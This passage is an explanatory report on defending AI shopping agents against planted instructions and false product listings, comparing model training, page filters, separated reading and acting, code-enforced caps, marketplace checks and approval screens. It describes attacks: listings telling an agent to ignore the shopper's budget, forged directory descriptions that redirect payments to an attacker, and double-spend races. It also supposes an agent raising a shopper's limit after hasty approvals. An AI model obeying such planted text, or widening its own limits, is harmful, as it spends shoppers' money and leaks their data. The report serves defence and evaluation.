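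The researchers tested the method on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. Fixed attacks in AgentDyn, a benchmark that includes shopping tasks, succeeded 22% of the time before training and never afterwards. In AgentDojo, which covers office, banking and travel tasks, an attacker could try up to 800 versions of an attack per task. The attacker's success rate fell from 81.3% to 8.8%, while the best earlier training method only reduced it to 78.8%. The trained model completed about as many harmless tasks as before.

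Planted instructions worked best in the mock-shop experiments when they resembled the user's task. In a third benchmark, such instructions still succeeded 12.3% of the time after training, compared with 7.6% for all attacks.

Training Qwen took only seven hours on eight Nvidia H200 chips because it reused attacks from an 18-hour run on 16 chips with a smaller model. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the two runs would cost about $1,000, plus fees for the models that wrote and judged the attacks. A small developer could afford that, but the training doesn't protect against a false capacity or an invented review.

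### Filtering what the agent reads and does

The simplest defence is to warn the model in its standing instructions. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), an agent without a warning tried to follow instructions in pop-ups in 98.8% of trials. With each of three warnings, it still tried in 97.1% to 98.2% of trials. Longer rules worked better in the deceptive-shop tests, but they stopped many legitimate purchases.

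Filters separate from the model give more protection. Anthropic's "auto mode" checks each page for planted instructions before the model acts on it, then checks the action the model chooses and blocks it if it is dangerous. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's safety tests, Anthropic describes 110 browser scenarios with ten attack attempts at each. Attacks succeeded in 2.64% of attempts without the filters and in none with them.

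That result is encouraging, but testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to Fable 5.1. Even with no successes in 110 scenarios, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could be as high as about 2.7%. In coding tests, the security company Gray Swan used an attacker it had trained on the test scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 56.9% of attempts without the page filter and 12.8% with it, and at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios.

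An agent's safety can depend on a model the user didn't choose. When Fable 5.1's filters for dangerous cyber or biology requests trigger, an older Claude model answers instead. In the browser tests, 21 of the 29 successful attacks manipulated one of these older models, as did every successful attack in the coding test without the page filter.

Anthropic's results have improved quickly. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time despite its safeguards. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in two of 14 such scenarios, or 14%, though the attacks may have differed. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

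### Separating reading from acting

A developer can also separate the part of an agent that reads listings from the part that places orders. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, uses two models. One receives only the shopper's request and writes a short program, such as "find kettles, discard any over $40, buy the one with the largest capacity". The other reads the listings and fills in the prices and capacities, but can't take any action. Ordinary software then runs the program. If a listing contains an instruction to send someone the shopper's address, the agent doesn't send it, because the program has no such step.

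This works best when the request specifies the steps in advance. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts AgentDyn's shopping tasks by how much they leave open. A request to save this month's invoices is fully specified. "Buy a smart watch" leaves the product open, so a listing can still influence the choice. A request to do whatever Alice asked in an email leaves even the action open, so the agent has to take instructions from the email.

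*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared CaMeL with PromptArmor, which uses a model to find and remove planted text. Both tests used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The table shows their results alongside the newer ones, and a dash means the test measured only attacks.

| Defence | Model | Attack success, before and after | Tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecPO training, fixed attacks | Qwen3.6-27B | 22.0%, 0% | 71.7%, 71.7% |
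| SecPO training, adaptive attacks | Qwen3.6-27B | 81.3%, 8.8% | 89.7%, 90.7% |
| Auto mode, browser | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64%, 0% | — |
| Page filter, coding | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9%, 12.8% | — |
| PromptArmor | GPT-4o mini | 45%, 12.5% | 70%, 75% |
| CaMeL | GPT-4o mini | 45%, 5% | 70%, 32.5% |

Another system, Progent, uses ordinary code to check each of an agent's actions against a written policy. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), attacks on it succeeded 2.6% to 4.2% of the time. But with Progent, the agent completed 28.5% of office tasks instead of 56.3% and needed about 15 times as many model calls. The test used a weak attack on a weak model, so a determined attacker might do better.

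Failed purchases can do more harm overall than the attacks a defence prevents. In the earlier example with one poisoned listing in 1,000, planted instructions worked on about 25 shopping trips in 10,000. A defence that cut completed purchases from 70% to 32.5% of trips would lose 3,750 purchases to prevent those 25 attacks. To justify that, each successful attack would have to do 150 times as much harm as a failed purchase. Buying the wrong kettle wouldn't do that much harm, but the theft of a shopper's address and order history might.

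### Limits in code and checks on facts

Ordinary code can enforce some rules exactly, whatever the model has read. Before an order goes through, the code compares the total, quantity, seller and delivery address with the shopper's limits. This takes almost no computation and adds no noticeable delay, but it rejects some good purchases. A $40 cap rules out a better kettle at $41, and a list of approved sellers rules out every new one. On a marketplace, the code has to check the third-party seller as well as the shop, or "buy only from Walmart" would allow purchases from anyone who sells there.

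To catch a false capacity in a kettle listing, the agent needs a source the seller doesn't control, such as the manufacturer's page or a test by a consumer organisation. Each check takes time, and an unbranded kettle may have no independent source. No one appears to have published a measurement of how much such checks reduce purchases of falsely described goods.

### What a marketplace can check

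A marketplace has records that an agent can't see, such as which accounts wrote a kettle's reviews, whether those accounts share a device, and how many buyers returned the kettle. These records can expose bought reviews even when the text looks ordinary. The marketplace can also search listings for sentences addressed to software, and run vision models on product images to find items the models misidentify, such as a toy watch they mistake for an Apple Watch.

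Wang and colleagues note that a marketplace could also flag reviews whose text and star rating disagree, though attackers can easily avoid this. Screening misses new accounts with no history, and screening that is too strict removes honest listings, such as one telling buyers to order a filter separately.

Since 2023, the INFORM Consumers Act has required US marketplaces to verify the identity and bank details of high-volume sellers. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar rule. Verification makes penalties more effective because a banned seller can't return under another name as easily, but it doesn't confirm product details such as a kettle's capacity.

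The marketplace can find that out by testing the kettle. A $200 test would add 4 cents to the cost of each kettle if the listing sells 5,000, and $10 if it sells 20. Testing best-sellers first would cost the least per order and protect the most shoppers.

### Weaknesses in the software around the model

Some attacks exploit the software that connects agents, services and payments. In *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, Louck (2026) examined three systems in July: CoralOS, which coordinates groups of agents and pays in cryptocurrency; Fetch.ai's uAgents, a framework for agents that contact one another; and AP2, Google's payment protocol. Louck counted 33 structural weaknesses, which an attacker can exploit whichever model the agent uses. There were 14 in AP2, eight in uAgents and 11 in CoralOS, one of which combines three others.

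Payment redirection shows how such flaws work. Suppose an agent looks for a booking service in a directory. The platform accepts the directory's description without checking who wrote it, and the description falsely states that payment must go to an account that belongs to an attacker. If the model relies on this description, the agent pays the attacker. The records look normal because the agent authorised the payment.

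Louck tested this false description on eight models, with 180 trials each. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose the attacker's account, Mistral Large did so in 99% of trials and GPT-4o in 68%. Llama 3.3 did so in 10%, while Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. But CoralOS also sent the money to whatever address the other company's server returned, a flaw that made the choice of model irrelevant.

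Louck's benchmark, AIP-Bench, checks for fixed signs that an attack succeeded, such as the attacker's account number in a payment request. This avoids the errors of having another language model judge the result.

The proposed defence, called PCAT, is a program that sits between agents and commerce services. It makes five kinds of check:

- whether a directory signed its response;
- whether a payment address belongs to the named recipient;
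- whether a request exposes a password or comes from an untrusted website;
- whether a payment is trying to spend the same money twice;
- whether the caller has permission for the action.

Louck tested PCAT on ten of the weaknesses. It blocked the attacks on nine and could only warn about the tenth. It let through all 10,000 harmless requests, and its slowest check typically took about 0.2 milliseconds. However, 14 of the 33 weaknesses are in places PCAT can't reach, such as stored files. These weaknesses include a gap in how AP2 enforces limits on whom an agent may pay, so a shopper who names three approved shops needs another check to enforce that choice. PCAT would also pass a false kettle listing if the directory's signature was genuine.

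Louck's reported 100% success rate covers only the attacks he ran on working systems. He established most of the AP2 weaknesses by reading Google's sample code, which companies may change before they use it. Google's reward programme for security flaws declined his AP2 reports. The payment-redirection test stopped before any money moved. The study didn't cover OpenAI's protocol, Visa's protocol or Walmart's gateway.

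Even payment software that works correctly can't fix a choice that an agent was manipulated into making. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) found that attacks on AP2 through product descriptions could change how agents ranked products.

### Capping, delaying and reversing payments

A spending cap works only if the software checks the balance and deducts the payment in one step. Suppose an agent has $50 left and two $40 orders arrive almost together. If the software checks both before deducting either, both go through. Louck tested a similar flaw with single-use payment tokens and two server processes. The processes accepted the same token twice in 30% of trials when the gap between check and deduction was 0.1 milliseconds, and in 57% when it was 2 milliseconds. Combining the two steps reduced the rate to zero.

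A payment company can also hold an unusual order for an hour and tell the shopper. This gives the shopper time to cancel, but the kettle may sell out in the meantime.

Alternatively, the marketplace can delay paying the seller. If it holds payments for two weeks and 500 people buy a bad $39 kettle in that time, it still has $19,500 for refunds. An honest seller with the same sales would have $19,500 tied up, which at 10% annual interest costs about 15 cents per kettle.

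A bank can reverse a card payment after a complaint, but a cryptocurrency payment is usually final. Reversals help only if the shopper notices the problem. They also cost honest shops money when customers make false complaints.

### Two bad kettles and a $40 limit

Suppose a shopper asks an agent for a kettle that holds at least 1.5 litres and costs no more than $40. A good one costs $38. Two dishonest sellers also offer kettles. One charges $49.99 and has planted an instruction telling the agent to ignore the shopper's budget. The other charges $39 for a half-litre kettle, but lists a false capacity and supports it with false reviews.

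| Defence | $49.99 kettle with a planted instruction | $39 kettle with false reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model and filters | Probably ignore the instruction | Find no instruction |
| Separate reading and acting | Keeps the $40 limit in the program | Fills in the false capacity |
| $40 cap in code | Stops the order | Allows it |
| Shopper's approval | Shows a price over the limit | Shows a suitable kettle |
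| Marketplace's checks | May find the instruction | May find the bought reviews, or measure the kettle |
| Refund | Not needed | Returns the money if the shopper complains |

The first kettle would have to get past several defences that work in different ways, and the cap alone would stop it. The second gets past most of them because they all accept the seller's description, so adding more defences of that kind wouldn't help.

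Rules in code can limit whatever the software can check without trusting the seller, including the amount spent, the number of items, who gets paid, the delivery address and the personal data the agent may send. They can't ensure that a $39 kettle is big enough, durable or safe, because checking that requires accurate information about the kettle. A spending cap doesn't limit the harm from a dangerous kettle, which could start a fire and cause far more than $39 of damage.

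### What shoppers notice on an approval screen

A shopper who checks a summary screen before approving a purchase can easily spot a wrong price, quantity or delivery address, and may also catch an altered photograph that fools the model. But if a kettle's listing gives a false capacity, the screen shows the same false figure, and it usually leaves out the cheaper kettles that the agent rejected. Approval also comes too late if the agent has already sent the shopper's address to an attacker.

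Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much the screen's design matters. Eighty volunteers each used one of four screens to decide on 12 requests from an agent, half of them harmful. In one example, a user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the file in the request contained the full invoice data.

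| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the result of the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

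The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, but people clearly did better when the screen showed more than a short description. For a kettle, a better screen would show the shopper's request beside the final total and the seller's name, and mark the capacity as the seller's unchecked claim. Ordinary code should copy these details from the checkout, because a manipulated model could write a harmless-looking summary.

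Even the best screen let through almost a quarter of the harmful requests. Real shoppers would probably do worse, because few people would keep reading carefully when harmful requests are so rare. Half the requests the volunteers saw were harmful. In the earlier example, only one in 400 would be, or one every eight years for a shopper who places 50 orders a year.

Perplexity and Anthropic both describe this approval fatigue as a core weakness, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of trust. An agent that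 raised a shopper's limit after 20 quick approvals could therefore be relying on approvals the shopper gave without reading the screens.

Frequent approval also takes a lot of time for the number of bad orders it stops. If 10,000 shoppers each spent 33 seconds on the best screen, they would spend 92 hours in total and, at the study's rates, stop 19 of the 25 bad orders, or about one for every five hours. Asking only about unusual orders makes more sense, such as those with a new seller, a changed address or a price close to the limit. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found in May that no product had adopted such risk-based prompts, though they were the only design claimed to combine little fatigue with high security. Software that judges the risk can also miss attacks. Hossain and colleagues' monitor, for example, detected 89.2% of harmful requests.

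### Who has reason to pay

Developers have a clear reason to stop attacks that steal data or make agents overspend, because these attacks hurt users, who may then leave. They have less reason to stop a planted instruction that swaps one acceptable kettle for another, because the shopper is still satisfied, the developer may still earn its usual commission, and only the honest seller loses. Developers also get little credit for resisting false claims, since published tests mostly measure resistance to planted instructions.

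A marketplace earns commission on false listings too, but it has reason to remove them if returns and lost customers cost it more than that commission. Fake reviews mislead people as well as agents, so even a shop that blocks agents benefits from removing them. Amazon has little reason to remove planted instructions that affect only outside agents, since it doesn't want those agents. Walmart does have a reason, because it needs their purchases to go well.

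Payment companies already pay for fraud checks, and caps cost them little. They have no similar reason to test kettles, because a payment for a bad kettle can be genuine. Honest sellers would gain from product tests, but a small seller can't spread the cost over many orders. A marketplace could charge all sellers a small fee to fund tests of the most popular products. Small sellers would help pay to test their larger rivals' products, but they would also lose fewer sales to false claims.

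Approval screens appeal to developers because shoppers spend their own time checking purchases. The screens can also shift blame to shoppers, since a shopper who approved the $39 kettle will find it harder to argue that the agent made the mistake. A developer that had to refund bad purchases would have more reason to improve the agent and to ask for approval only when it helps.
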